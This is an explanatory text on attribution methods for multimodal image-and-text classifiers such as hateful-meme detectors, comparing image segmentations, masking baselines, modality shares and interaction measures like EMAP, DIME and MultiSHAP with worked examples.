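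An attribution describes what happens when a unit is missing, so dividing the input differently changes what the attributions measure. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about LIME's list of ones and zeros. The division determines how many entries the list has and what each entry refers to. It also affects whether masking a unit leaves a believable picture.

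The way an image is divided can change how much the picture seems to matter relative to the text. In the two-unit meme, SHAP gives the picture and the text 0.4 each. Suppose that a superpixel algorithm cuts the picture in two, with the skunk's head in one part and its tail in the other, and that the classifier responds only when it has both parts and the text. SHAP then gives each of the three units 0.27. The picture's parts add up to 0.53, so the picture seems to matter twice as much as the text, although the classifier hasn't changed. The three scores still add up to 0.8, as the efficiency property requires, but that property doesn't determine how the total is divided between picture and text.

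Parcalabescu and Frank reduce this problem by using smaller image patches for longer texts, but a patch score then refers to a smaller area in a meme with a long caption than in one with a short caption.

Experiments confirm that the way an image is divided affects LIME's explanation. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained a network to detect malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly, they compared LIME's highest-scoring superpixel with the area people had marked as relevant. The overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, averaged 0.52 with default Quickshift, 0.89 with tuned Quickshift, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed.

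The researchers tuned the algorithms to maximise this overlap, so the figures are close to a best case. Overlap with human markings also measures plausibility, so even a perfect explanation should score badly if the network relied on something other than the parasite. Schallner and colleagues do not expect the ranking to hold everywhere. Compact-Watershed makes small, even superpixels, which suit a small parasite but might suit large, uneven features less well.

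*AttributionLab* (2023) directly tests faithfulness in a controlled environment. LIME passed both versions of the test when its regions came from SAM (Segment Anything Model), a neural network that outlines objects. It failed one version when the regions came from Quickshift and the other when they came from Felzenszwalb, both of which are superpixel algorithms. A report on whether LIME is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it names the algorithm that divided the image.

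### Text boxes, grids and a hidden shortcut

Telnoff and colleagues examined how images are divided most thoroughly, using scanned documents. They trained ResNet-50 on 320,000 documents from RVL-CDIP, a dataset with 16 document types, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. These three types look alike, and the classifier often confused them. ResNet-50 takes only images, so it received the words on a document as pixels. The study doesn't cover the separate text input of a vision-language classifier, but it is relevant to the words printed on a meme.

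The team ran LIME with black masks and between 100 and 8,000 samples, and compared several ways of dividing the document. They tried Quickshift, SLIC, a plain grid, and text boxes, which are rectangles that an optical character recognition (OCR) program draws around pieces of text. They also tried combinations that kept the text boxes whole and divided the rest of the document with a grid.

Stability here is the rank correlation between repeated runs on the same document, where 1 means every run put the units in the same order. The surrogate's fit is *R*², the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the linear model reproduces. Insertion scores come from restoring units in order of importance, and deletion scores come from removing them in that order. A good explanation should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

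| Division | Rank correlation | Surrogate fit (*R*²) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one unit for the rest | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
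| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes had the best insertion and deletion scores and nearly the best stability and fit. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to the boxes matching the structure of a document, whereas superpixels break text and layout into irregular fragments. But the most stable division was the plain 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the layout. Stability also fell from 0.843 to 0.615 as the grid around the text boxes became finer. LIME estimates one coefficient per unit, so with a fixed number of samples, more units make each estimate noisier. The number of units probably explains much of the difference in stability, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of meaningful boundaries.

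Segmenting images with SLIC gave much more stable explanations than Quickshift, but the surrogate fit the classifier less closely, so an explanation can be repeatable without being a good fit. Even the best surrogate left more than 40% of the variation in the classifier's output unexplained.

The insertion and deletion scores are difficult to compare between divisions. Quickshift's deletion score was 0.073, and a low deletion score is normally good, but its insertion score was just as low. The classifier's output was apparently low for most partly masked documents, whichever superpixels they contained. Adding the rest of the document as a single unit to the same text boxes cut the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179, probably because the white paper could now turn black as well. This changes the test along with the explanation.

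Many RVL-CDIP documents carry identification codes typical of their class, and earlier research had found that classifiers use these codes as a shortcut instead of relying on the content. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. When LIME used text boxes as units, it ranked the code first in 15 of them. When it used SLIC segments, the code was in the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, and in one case it was 71st.

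SLIC hid the code because a superpixel tends to merge a short string of characters with the blank paper around it, which averages the code's effect with that of an irrelevant area. The comparison covers only documents where the text boxes had already ranked the code first, so it doesn't measure how often SLIC would find a code that text boxes miss. Still, an analyst who had only the SLIC maps for those 10 documents would have had little reason to suspect the code. A watermark in the corner of a meme could escape notice in the same way.

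### Regions and objects as units

Photographs have no text boxes or columns, but they can still be divided into units by content. *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2023) takes the units from the model's own image encoder. The last layer of a convolutional network holds a list of activations for each position on a coarse grid. The method approximates all these lists as mixtures of *k* recurring patterns. For each pattern, it makes a heat map of where the pattern is strong, enlarges the map to the size of the picture and converts it into a mask. One additional mask covers whatever is left over.

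Between 8 and 12 such regions were usually enough. With 11 units, 2,048 runs of the model cover every possible combination, so SHAP needs no sampling. The researchers show that the same number of runs gives unreliable maps when a grid divides the image into 256 squares.

The regions were tested on OFA, a generative model that answers questions about pictures. OFA outputs sentences instead of class scores, so the test measured how far the meaning of its answer shifted when regions were missing. In one picture, for which OFA answered "drinking", a single region covered most of the glass, while a square grid split the glass across several cells.

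In a test with 40 pictures, 14 AI researchers rated explanations from 1 (best) to 5. The regions scored better than squares for detail (2.18 against 2.46) and satisfaction (2.32 against 2.51), and about the same for completeness (2.50 against 2.48). The differences are small, and the raters agreed little (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement). The ratings measure plausibility, so they do not show that the regions explained OFA more faithfully.

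Some regions followed things a person would name, such as a face, a glass or a shirt, but others followed the edges and corners of the picture. The method gives less detail with image encoders that cut the picture into patches, and it works poorly with object detectors, which VisualBERT and LXMERT use as encoders, because the detected boxes overlap too much. For such models, Cafagna and colleagues suggest taking the regions from a separate segmentation model. This keeps the explanation black-box, but the regions no longer come from the model under study.

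*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) uses whole objects as units. PixelSHAP finds the objects with one model, outlines them with another, and estimates a Shapley value for each object. It first masks each object alone, then samples combinations. Like Cafagna and colleagues, Goldshmidt explains generated answers, measuring how similar they remain to the original answer when objects are masked. To explain a meme classifier, an analyst could replace this similarity with the probability of "hateful".

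A mask that follows a skunk's outline exactly leaves a skunk-shaped hole, from which the model may still recognise the animal. A rectangular mask hides the shape but may also cover part of a neighbouring object, whose effect then counts towards the skunk's score. PixelSHAP's preferred mask is a rectangle that leaves neighbouring objects visible.

Goldshmidt compared the three masks on pictures for which GPT-4o had written a question and named the object needed to answer it. When explaining Gemini 2.0 Flash, PixelSHAP ranked the named object first in 67% of cases with the preferred mask, 60% with exact outlines and 58% with plain rectangles. For the open model LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the figures were 50%, 49% and 44%. Choosing the object nearest the centre was right in 37% of cases, and choosing the largest was right in 23%.

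GPT-4o names the object that it judges should matter, but the model under study may not have used that object. A low figure can therefore mean either a bad explanation or a good explanation of a model that relied on something else. Goldshmidt attributes the commercial models' higher figures to more precise attention to the relevant objects, but better explanations of those models could also have produced them.

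Dividing the image into objects works well for the skunk meme, where the visual half of the joke depends on one animal. But PixelSHAP masks only the objects it detects, so anything else, such as the lighting or an undetected symbol on a wall, stays visible in every run and never receives a score.

### Subwords, words and phrases

Many text encoders split rare words into smaller pieces called subwords or tokens. An encoder might split "stinkiest" into "stink" and "iest", and a deliberately misspelled insult into several fragments. If an analyst treats every token as a unit, some masked inputs will contain half a word. Masking all the pieces of a word together avoids this. Adding up the pieces' separate SHAP scores is not equivalent, for the same reason that cutting the picture in two raised its total from 0.4 to 0.53.

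Scoring words one at a time causes difficulties with negation. Suppose a classifier for hostility gives these invented outputs:

- "you are not welcome here": 0.9
- "you are welcome here": 0.1
- "you are not here": 0.3
- "you are here": 0.2

If "not" and "welcome" are the only units, SHAP gives "not" 0.45 and "welcome" 0.25. A heat map would show "welcome" as a hostile word, although adding it to "you are here" makes the line friendlier. The score is correct by SHAP's definition, because "welcome" greatly raises the output when "not" is present. But a reader who takes the score as the word's own meaning will misunderstand the classifier. As a single unit, "not welcome" would score 0.7, which is easier to interpret.

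Idioms raise a different problem. Suppose a classifier for threats gives "break a leg" a low score, and an analyst wants to know whether it has learned that the phrase wishes a performer luck. Masking "leg" leaves "break a", and masking "break" leaves "a leg". None of the masked versions expresses the literal threat, so the word scores can't show how the classifier's response to the idiom differs from its response to a real threat. Comparing the output with that for "fracture your leg" would be more informative, but it requires replacing the phrase rather than masking it.

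Word order gets no score of its own, because masking can hide words but not reorder them. Masking can't turn "dogs chase skunks" into "skunks chase dogs", so a classifier that ignores word order could receive the same scores as one that uses it. Deleting words can also accidentally create a new meaning, as when removing "funny" and "but" from "they are not funny but dangerous" leaves "they are not dangerous". Replacing the removed words with placeholders at least keeps "not" and "dangerous" apart.

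Treating phrases as units helps with negation and idioms, but someone has to choose the phrases. If the analyst doesn't recognise an idiom and group its words, its effect will be spread thinly over the individual words. Cafagna and colleagues point out that neither words nor patches are independent of their neighbours, and mention versions of SHAP that group units into a hierarchy. Even with these larger units, a phrase's score doesn't show which reading of the phrase the classifier responded to.

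### What replaces a masked unit

To mask parts of an image, RISE and Telnoff et al. use black, while LIME can fill each superpixel with its own average colour or a fixed colour such as grey. For text, LIME usually deletes words, while SHAP masks or removes tokens (Zia and Malik, *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, 2026).

None of these replacements is neutral for every input. A black mask barely changes the black fur of a skunk, so the fur may score close to zero even if the classifier relies on it. Filling each superpixel with its average colour has a similar weakness, because superpixels group pixels of similar colour. The skunk's stripe stays white and its fur stays dark, so only the texture disappears. Blurring preserves colours and rough shapes but makes small print illegible, so on a meme it could remove the printed words while leaving the animal recognisable.

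The effect on the scores can be large. In the two-unit example, the text with a black picture gives an output of 0.1. If a grey picture raised that output to 0.5 and the other three outputs stayed the same, SHAP would give the text 0.6 and the picture 0.2, instead of 0.4 each. Both results describe the same classifier and differ only in whether the skunk is compared with a black rectangle or a grey one.

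Masked inputs also look unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's output for a photograph with half its superpixels blacked out may reflect the black patches as much as the missing content. Most of LIME's image samples look like this. The low insertion and deletion scores for Quickshift suggest how serious the problem can be, since black patches almost anywhere on a document seemed to keep the output low.

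*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes filling the gaps with synthesised content. LIME-G, its version of LIME, changes only this step. The inputs look more natural, but the explanation now also depends on what the generative model produces. If the model replaced the skunk with grass or roses, the score would measure the effect of the skunk compared with that replacement. If it replaced the skunk with another dark animal, the skunk might seem not to matter.

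For text, the [MASK] token suits models such as LXMERT, whose training included predicting masked words. CLIP was trained on complete captions, without placeholders. Two models can therefore respond differently to the same masked caption because of how they were trained, even if they use its words in the same way. Deleting words avoids unfamiliar tokens, but it shortens the text and moves the remaining words together.

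### Removing the whole picture or the whole text

A simple way to measure how much a model uses the picture is to remove it entirely and calculate how much the model's accuracy drops. Parcalabescu and Frank show that this fails when the task is to judge whether a picture and a text match.

When a photograph's importance is measured by how much accuracy drops without it, the result depends on whether the photograph and caption matched to begin with. For example, a model that compares a photograph of a dog with a caption about a cat correctly outputs "no match". It gives the same output without the photograph, because the caption describes nothing in an empty picture. Accuracy is 1 both times, so the photograph's measured importance is 0, even though the model used it. If the caption had described the dog, removing the photograph would have changed a correct "match" to a wrong "no match", and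 its importance would have been 1. Replacing the photograph with an unrelated one does not solve the problem, since that would not match the caption either.

The measure also fails when the model's original answer is wrong. Accuracy is then 0 with the photograph and probably 0 without it, so the photograph again seems unimportant, although it may have caused the mistake.

Parcalabescu and Frank therefore use SHAP, which tracks the model's score instead of its accuracy. If masking "cat" raises the match score for the dog photograph, "cat" receives a negative attribution, which shows that the word affected the comparison. However, SHAP still requires a baseline score for a blank picture with a fully masked caption. The attributions add up to the difference between the original score and this baseline, but it isn't clear whether a blank picture and a masked caption should count as a match.

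A hateful-meme classifier's score with the text removed is easier to interpret, because a picture without words can still be hateful or harmless. But removing the text input from a meme often leaves the words in the image, so the score doesn't reflect the picture alone.

### When the same words arrive twice

A meme's words are part of its image, and a typical hateful-meme classifier also receives them as a separate text input. If its image encoder can recognize written words, the classifier gets them from both inputs.

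*Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) offers indirect evidence that CLIP's image encoder can do this. It compares a classifier trained only on CLIP's image vectors with one trained only on its text vectors. The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful meme scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. On Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset, the image-only classifier reached 79.57% and the text-only classifier 63.01%. HateCLIPper, which combines both kinds of vector, reached 80.82%, only about one point more than the image-only classifier.

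The researchers say that the image-only classifier probably did so well because the text is embedded in the picture and CLIP has some ability to read it, which would explain why a separate text input adds so little. But the pictures may also contain more useful information than the words, and CLIP's image vectors may be better suited to the task. The gap was about six points on a set of COVID-19 memes and less than one on a set about US politics. A more direct test would erase the printed words, fill in the background and check how far the image-only score falls.

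If the classifier can read a meme's words in both the text input and the picture, masking only one copy understates their effect. Suppose the skunk meme has three units: the animal, the words in the text input and the same words printed on the picture. The output is 0.9 if the animal and at least one copy of the words are present, and 0.1 otherwise. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, because the other remains. LIME with a very narrow kernel therefore gives each copy a weight of 0 and the animal a weight of 0.8, although removing both copies would lower the output by 0.8.

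SHAP does better because it also evaluates inputs from which one copy of the words is already missing. It gives the animal 0.53 and each copy of the words 0.13. The words get 0.27 in total, compared with 0.4 when they appear only once. If the analyst counts everything in the picture as "image", the image gets 0.67 and the text 0.13, even though the classifier needs the words just as much as the animal.

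RISE has the same difficulty if it masks only the picture. The text input still supplies the words in every masked run, so the printed caption scores no higher than an irrelevant border. The map accurately reflects the effect of covering the printed caption, but it doesn't show whether the caption's content matters.

An analyst can avoid the problem by treating both copies of a word as one unit. OCR can locate the printed word, and each run masks its box together with the matching word in the text input. In the example, this restores the two-unit meme, with 0.4 for the animal and 0.4 for the words. The boxes also cover the part of the picture behind the letters, so some of the picture's effect may be credited to the words. Filling in the background reduces this error but again requires a generative model. Masking the copies separately is still useful for finding out which one the classifier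 relies on, as long as the analyst also includes a run with both masked.

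## Separating the image, the text and their combination

A moderator may want to know whether a classifier flagged a meme because of the picture, the words or the two together. Adding up the patch scores and the word scores separately gives an estimate of how much each input mattered. It doesn't show whether the classifier combined them, which takes a different kind of measurement.

### Shares of a prediction

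MM-SHAP, the method of Parcalabescu and Frank, turns the Shapley values for one input into a percentage for each modality, meaning each kind of input. It adds up the absolute values for the words and for the patches,

Φ_T = Σ |φⱼ| over the words, Φ_I = Σ |φⱼ| over the patches,

and divides each sum by the total. The text share is Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I), and the image share is the rest.

Parcalabescu and Frank black out patches of the picture before the image encoder runs. LXMERT's object detector mixes information from neighbouring areas, so removing a region's vector afterwards could leave information about that region in other vectors. Special tokens that gather information from both inputs always score zero, because their effect belongs to neither input.

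In 2022 they applied the method to models that judge whether a caption matches a photograph. On matching pairs from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the text share averaged 50.3% for CLIP, 35.5% for LXMERT and 63.4% for a version of ALBEF trained for image retrieval. Earlier studies, which relied on changes in accuracy, had disagreed about whether such models favour text or images. These results suggest that the balance depends on the model.

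The text share also depends on the input. When random captions replaced the matching ones, LXMERT's text share rose from 35.5% to 62.8% and ALBEF's fell from 63.4% to 54.3%. Shares also varied between individual examples, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. A statement such as "LXMERT relies mostly on the picture" is therefore true only of a particular task and set of examples.

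The text share is almost unrelated to whether the model is right. In one counting test, the wrong captions contained small numbers and the correct ones larger numbers. LXMERT ranked the correct caption higher in only 42.6% of cases, compared with 69.2% in an easier version, but its text share was nearly the same (46.4% in the harder test and 47.3% in the easier one).

Among other things, a share leaves out the sign of each score. Suppose the picture scores +0.4 and two words score +0.3 and −0.3. The text share is 60%, although the words' effects cancel out. A moderator would be wrong to read "60% text" as "the words were the main reason for the flag". Parcalabescu and Frank drop the sign on purpose, because they want to know whether the model used a word, whichever way it pushed the output.

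Absolute values also make sampling error look like influence. A word with no effect may get an attribution of +0.02 in one run and −0.02 in the next, and both count as 0.02. With similar numbers of patches and words, this noise moves the share towards 50%, so a share near 50% is weaker evidence than a lopsided one. Parcalabescu and Frank report that the number of sampled sets makes very little difference to averages over a dataset, but they took ten times as many samples for the individual examples they show.

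The image share also depends on how the input is divided into units. Splitting the skunk picture into two units, as in the previous section, raises the image share from 50% to 67% without any change to the classifier.

### One surrogate for both inputs

Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, obtain shares from a surrogate like LIME's instead of from Shapley values. Like the joint version of LIME described earlier, their method fits a single linear model *g*, with coefficients β, to patches and words together. The fit minimises

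(1/2*N*) Σ π(*z*)[*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + λ(1 − ρ) Σ τₘ‖βₘ‖₂ + λρ‖β‖₁.

The first term is LIME's weighted squared error. In the second, βₘ lists the coefficients for one modality, and ‖βₘ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Because this penalty applies to the list as a whole, it can set every coefficient for the text or the image to zero at once. The weight τₘ corrects for modalities with more units. The last term adds up the absolute values of all the coefficients and removes weak units individually. λ sets the overall strength of the penalties, and ρ the balance between them.

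The same fit therefore gives a score for each unit and one for each modality, ‖βₘ‖₂. Qin and colleagues also report shares based on absolute coefficients, much like MM-SHAP's. In one of their examples, a medical model used a chest X-ray, clinical notes and vital signs to predict edema, a build-up of fluid, with 97.7% probability. Nearly all the weight fell on the word "edema" in the notes, so the model may have mostly repeated what someone had already written down.

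LEMON also tries to correct the imbalance in LIME's distance measure, which counts masking the skunk picture as a bigger change than masking its text. It calculates the proportion masked in each modality, divides each proportion by its interquartile range across the samples, and averages the results. This doesn't necessarily remove the imbalance. If each unit has a 50% chance of being masked, the interquartile range is about 0.33 for six words and 0.125 for sixteen patches, so masking the whole picture still counts as a much larger change than masking all the words.

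LEMON runs the classifier far fewer times than MM-SHAP does (see the next section). But Qin and colleagues describe LEMON's explanations as first-order, meaning that they are sums of separate effects.

### Why single scores cannot reveal a combination

The two-unit meme from earlier shows the problem with first-order scores. Its classifier gives a high output only when the picture and the text are both present. The table compares this classifier with an additive one, in which the picture and the text each raise the output by 0.4 on their own.

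| | Combining classifier | Additive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a blank input | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output for the picture alone | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Output for the text alone | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Output for both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| SHAP, picture and text | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| LIME with equal weights, picture and text | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Interaction term | 0.8 | 0 |

The interaction term is

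*f*(both) − *f*(picture) − *f*(text) + *f*(blank).

The interaction term is the output for the image and text together minus the output predicted by adding their separate effects to the blank output. For the combining classifier, the separate effects are zero, so the predicted output is 0.1 and the interaction term is 0.8. For the additive classifier, the predicted output of 0.9 matches the actual output, so the interaction term is zero.

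SHAP and equally weighted LIME give the same scores for the two classifiers, so MM-SHAP gives each a text share of 50%. But if a platform removed everything rated above 0.4, the additive classifier would take down the skunk photograph even with no text on it, while the combining classifier would not.

Other first-order scores also can't establish whether the units work together. RISE gives each unit 0.5 for the combining classifier and 0.7 for the additive one, but both figures are 0.2 above each classifier's average output, so the maps look the same. LIME with a very narrow kernel gives 0.8 and 0.4, which distinguishes these two classifiers. But an additive model with raw outputs of −0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 would also get 0.8 for each unit, so a score of 0.8 doesn't show that the units work together.

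The error of LIME's linear fit is more informative. With equal weights, the surrogate is off by 0.2 on all four inputs for the combining classifier and exact for the additive one. In a meme with 22 units, however, a poor fit could just as easily come from two interacting patches or two interacting words, as in "not welcome".

Whether the image and text interact can depend on the scale of the output. Suppose a classifier's raw scores, or logits, are −4 for the blank input, −1 for the picture or the text alone, and 2 for both. The logits are additive, since each input adds 3. The corresponding probabilities are 0.02, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.88, which give an interaction term of 0.36. An analyst therefore has to state the scale of any reported interaction.

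### Averaging over other pairings

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, measure interaction without masking anything. Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection), replaces a model's outputs with the closest ones that an additive model could produce. For a set of *N* image-text pairs, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on all *N*² combinations of a text with an image, including the mismatched ones.
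2. For each text, average the outputs over all the images.
3. For each image, average the outputs over all the texts.
4. For each original pair, add its text average and its image average, and subtract the average over all *N*² outputs.

Hessel and Lee prove that the result has a lower squared error over these combinations than any other additive model. The difference between the original output and this result is the interaction between image and text.

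Two pictures, the skunk and the roses, can be paired with two lines of text, "love the way you smell today" and "skunks have a very particular smell". If the classifier gives 0.9 to the skunk with the compliment and 0.1 to each of the other three combinations, the skunk and the compliment both average 0.5, and the overall average is 0.3. The additive part of the 0.9 is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the remaining 0.2 is the interaction.

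The earlier interaction term of 0.8 compares the output with a prediction from the other three cells alone. EMAP fits its additive model to all four cells, including the one with 0.9, so the error is spread among them. The error is +0.2 for the skunk with the compliment and for the roses with the sentence about skunks, and −0.2 for the other two combinations. Adding the first two errors and subtracting the other two, as in the interaction term, gives 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8.

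EMAP's remainder also depends on the other examples in the set. With *N* pictures and *N* texts, if one combination scored 0.9 and all the others 0.1, the remainder for that combination would be 0.8 × (1 − 1/*N*)². That is 0.2 for two pairs, 0.65 for ten and almost 0.8 for 500. A small remainder in a small set therefore doesn't show that the classifier barely combines its inputs.

The calculation is simple for CLIP, whose similarity score is the dot product of an image vector *v* and a text vector *t*, both scaled to length one. The remainder is (*v* − *v̄*) · (*t* − *t̄*), where *v̄* and *t̄* are the average vectors for the set. This remainder can be large even though CLIP combines the image and text only at the end.

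Hessel and Lee first tested EMAP on tasks that require interaction. In a synthetic task, the label depended on whether the product of two vectors was positive. A neural network reached 99.0% accuracy, but its additive projection reached only 53.8%, close to guessing. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, projection reduced LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%. That was still above the 23.4% scored by always giving the most common answer, so an additive model could get a fair number of questions right.

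The next experiments covered seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture or the intention behind an Instagram post. Removing the interactions between image and text made almost no difference on six of them. On one sentiment task, a linear model reached 76.1% and a more flexible model 80.9%. The flexible model's additive projection, which leaves out those interactions, still reached 80.7%, so nearly all the improvement must have come from better use of each input separately.

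On those six tasks, the best model and its projection chose the same class in over 95% of cases. On the seventh, which concerned how the text and image of a tweet relate to each other, the projection scored 2.4 points lower than the model. These results show that high accuracy on an image-text task is poor evidence that a model combines image and text, even if it is capable of doing so. They do not show that current meme classifiers are additive, because none of the seven tasks used hateful memes and the models are from 2020 or earlier.

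Hessel and Lee suggest that the tasks may not need interaction, that the models may have needed more data to learn it, or that the encoders may have been too weak to supply anything worth combining. EMAP can't distinguish between these explanations, because it describes one trained model on one set of examples.

EMAP avoids the unnatural look of masked inputs because it uses only complete images and texts. Some combinations are still odd, such as a birthday greeting over a photograph of a traffic jam. The number of runs also grows with the square of the number of pairs. For large datasets, Hessel and Lee suggest random subsets of about 500 pairs, which still require about 250,000 runs.

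### Explaining the two parts separately

EMAP shows how much of an output comes from the interaction between image and text, but not which patches or words were involved. *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) adds this step. It uses the same averages as EMAP to split the model's logit into an additive part and a remainder, then runs LIME on each part twice, once masking the image while keeping the text fixed and once masking the text while keeping the image fixed. This gives four explanations, two for the image and the text on their own and two for the role of each in the interaction.

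In one example, LXMERT answers "glass" to the question "What is the table made of?" Ordinary LIME highlights parts of the table and a glass bottle. DIME's explanation of the image alone highlights the bottle, a wine glass and the table, all of which are evidence for "glass" if one ignores the question. DIME's interaction map highlights only the table, which suggests that the question directed the model to the right object.

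Running LIME on top of EMAP directly would take about ten million model runs for each explanation, with 1,000 LIME samples and 100 image-text pairs. Lyu and colleagues reduce this to about 100,000 by storing the outputs for all the original image-text combinations and recalculating only those affected by the masked input.

DIME was tested on a synthetic task in which the true effects were known. Each example consisted of two lists of ten numbers, and the label depended on the sum of all twenty plus the product of the two lists. DIME's scores for each list on its own correlated at about 0.98 with the true separate effects, and its interaction scores correlated at about 0.95 with the true products. Each set of scores had a correlation close to zero with the other kind of effect. Ordinary LIME's scores correlated at 0.63 to 0.70 with both kinds, so they mixed the two.

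Another test kept the image the same and changed the question. For LXMERT, the explanation of the image alone hardly changed (average cosine distance 0.001), while the image's part in the interaction changed a lot (0.808). The first result follows almost directly from how DIME defines the image's separate effect, so it mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The second shows that the interaction scores depend on the question, but not whether they change in the right way.

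Lyu and colleagues also tested whether DIME helps people. Five annotators with some knowledge of machine learning judged whether LXMERT had relied mainly on the text, the image, their interaction, or both separate and joint effects for each of 52 answers. They saw LIME explanations first and DIME's afterwards. Their average confidence rose from 2.23 to 3.77 out of 5, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.18 to 0.57.

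Agreement increased considerably, but the study has two weaknesses. Everyone saw DIME second, so some of the added confidence may have come from looking at the same answer again. The study also had no correct answer to compare with, and five people could agree on a wrong account of a model. Because DIME shows the separate and joint effects in different panels, people would probably find the question easier even if the panels were inaccurate.

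People also used DIME to judge whether LXMERT had found the parts of the picture that the question was about. They reached a verdict for 118 of 140 answers. The published breakdown adds up to 138 verdicts, not 118, so its proportions are unreliable, but the individual cases are more informative. In eight of them, the model relied on the wrong object, which happened to have the property in question. When asked about a dog's paws, for instance, it relied on a nearby cat that was also white. Neither accuracy nor a text share would have shown that the model was using the wrong object.

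DIME needs a continuous output. When Lyu and colleagues tried it on a system that returns only an answer, masking rarely changed that answer, and the explanations were often meaningless. DIME also doesn't connect particular words with particular image regions. For the skunk meme, it might highlight the animal in one panel and "smell" and "today" in another, and the reader would have to guess which word went with the animal.

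### Scores for pairs of units

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, give a score to every pair of a patch and a word. For a patch *i*, a word *j* and a set *S* of other units, they calculate

Δ(*S*) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) + *v*(*S*).

This is the interaction term from the two-unit example, but with the units in *S* also visible. The pair's score, the Shapley interaction index, is a weighted average of Δ(*S*) over all such sets. For the two-unit meme there is only the empty set, so the score is 0.8 for the combining classifier and 0 for the additive one. (Wang and Wang's definition halves the index, but their sampling formula doesn't. The figures here are not halved.)

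A positive interaction score means that the patch and the word raise the output more together than separately. When CLIP scored a photograph of a baby holding a banana against the correct caption, the positive interactions were concentrated on the banana. When the caption mentioned a watermelon instead, the interactions on the banana were negative.

Negative scores are harder to interpret because, as Wang and Wang note, they can mean either conflict or redundancy. In the earlier example, the same words appear in both the text input and the image, and either copy is enough on its own. Their interaction score is −0.4, so on a map the printed caption would seem to conflict with the text input, even though it only repeats the same words.

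Wang and Wang summarise each example by its synergy ratio, the sum of the positive scores divided by the sum of all the absolute scores. The average over 500 examples was 0.515 for a question-answering model on VQA 2.0, 0.517 for a model that diagnoses rare diseases from photographs of faces, and 0.558 and 0.537 for CLIP on two sets of captioned photographs. They interpret values above 0.5 as a sign that the model relies mainly on inputs that reinforce each other. But random errors scattered evenly around zero would also give 0.5, so averages this close to it are weak evidence of this. The ratio also doesn't measure how strong the interactions are, since doubling every score leaves it unchanged.

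Like first-order scores, pairwise interaction scores are ambiguous. Suppose a classifier's output is 0.9 only if the skunk, the word "smell" and the rest of the sentence are all present, and 0.1 otherwise. The skunk then gets an interaction score of 0.4 with "smell" and 0.4 with the rest of the sentence. Another classifier might give 0.5 to the skunk with either part of the sentence, 0.9 to the skunk with both, and 0.1 otherwise. The scores are again 0.4 and 0.4, although part of the sentence is enough to raise this classifier's output. The only pairwise interaction that would distinguish the classifiers is between the two parts of the text, and MultiSHAP doesn't calculate interactions within the text.

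Wang and Wang acknowledge that their method covers only pairs and that including larger groups would require more computation. The method is already slow for routine use. One explanation with 49 patches and 128 sampled sets took 70 seconds on a laptop.

### Swapping the picture or the words

A more direct test of whether a classifier combines image and text is to change one of them and see whether its prediction changes when it should. Kiela and colleagues built such changes, called benign confounders, into the Hateful Memes dataset. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for the smallest replacement of the picture or the text that would make the meme harmless. For the skunk meme, one version keeps the compliment and replaces the skunk with roses, while another keeps the skunk and replaces the compliment with "skunks have a very particular smell".

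A classifier that receives only the text must give the same output for the original and the version with roses, so it gets one of them wrong. A classifier that uses only the picture has the same problem with the two skunk memes. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful because of the combination of picture and text, 20% are harmless versions with a new picture, and 20% are harmless versions with a new text. Another 10% are hateful because of the picture or the text alone, and the last 10% are unrelated harmless memes.

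The term "image confounder" is easy to confuse because two papers use it in opposite senses. Kiela and colleagues use it for the version with roses, because the image has changed. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) uses it for memes that share an image and differ in their text.

Swapping produces a complete, ordinary-looking meme, so the classifier isn't reacting to the black patches or placeholders that masking introduces. People have also judged the correct label for the altered meme, so the test shows whether the classifier combines the picture and the text correctly, not only that they interact.

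*Text or Image?* (2024) compares a classifier's results on the two kinds of swap and reports a difference of 0.18 in F1 score, which balances missed detections against false alarms. The researchers conclude that the classifier was highly sensitive to changing only the text, but not to changing only the image. If so, it would tend to treat the compliment over roses much like the compliment over a skunk. An attribution map for either meme could still give the picture a sizeable score.

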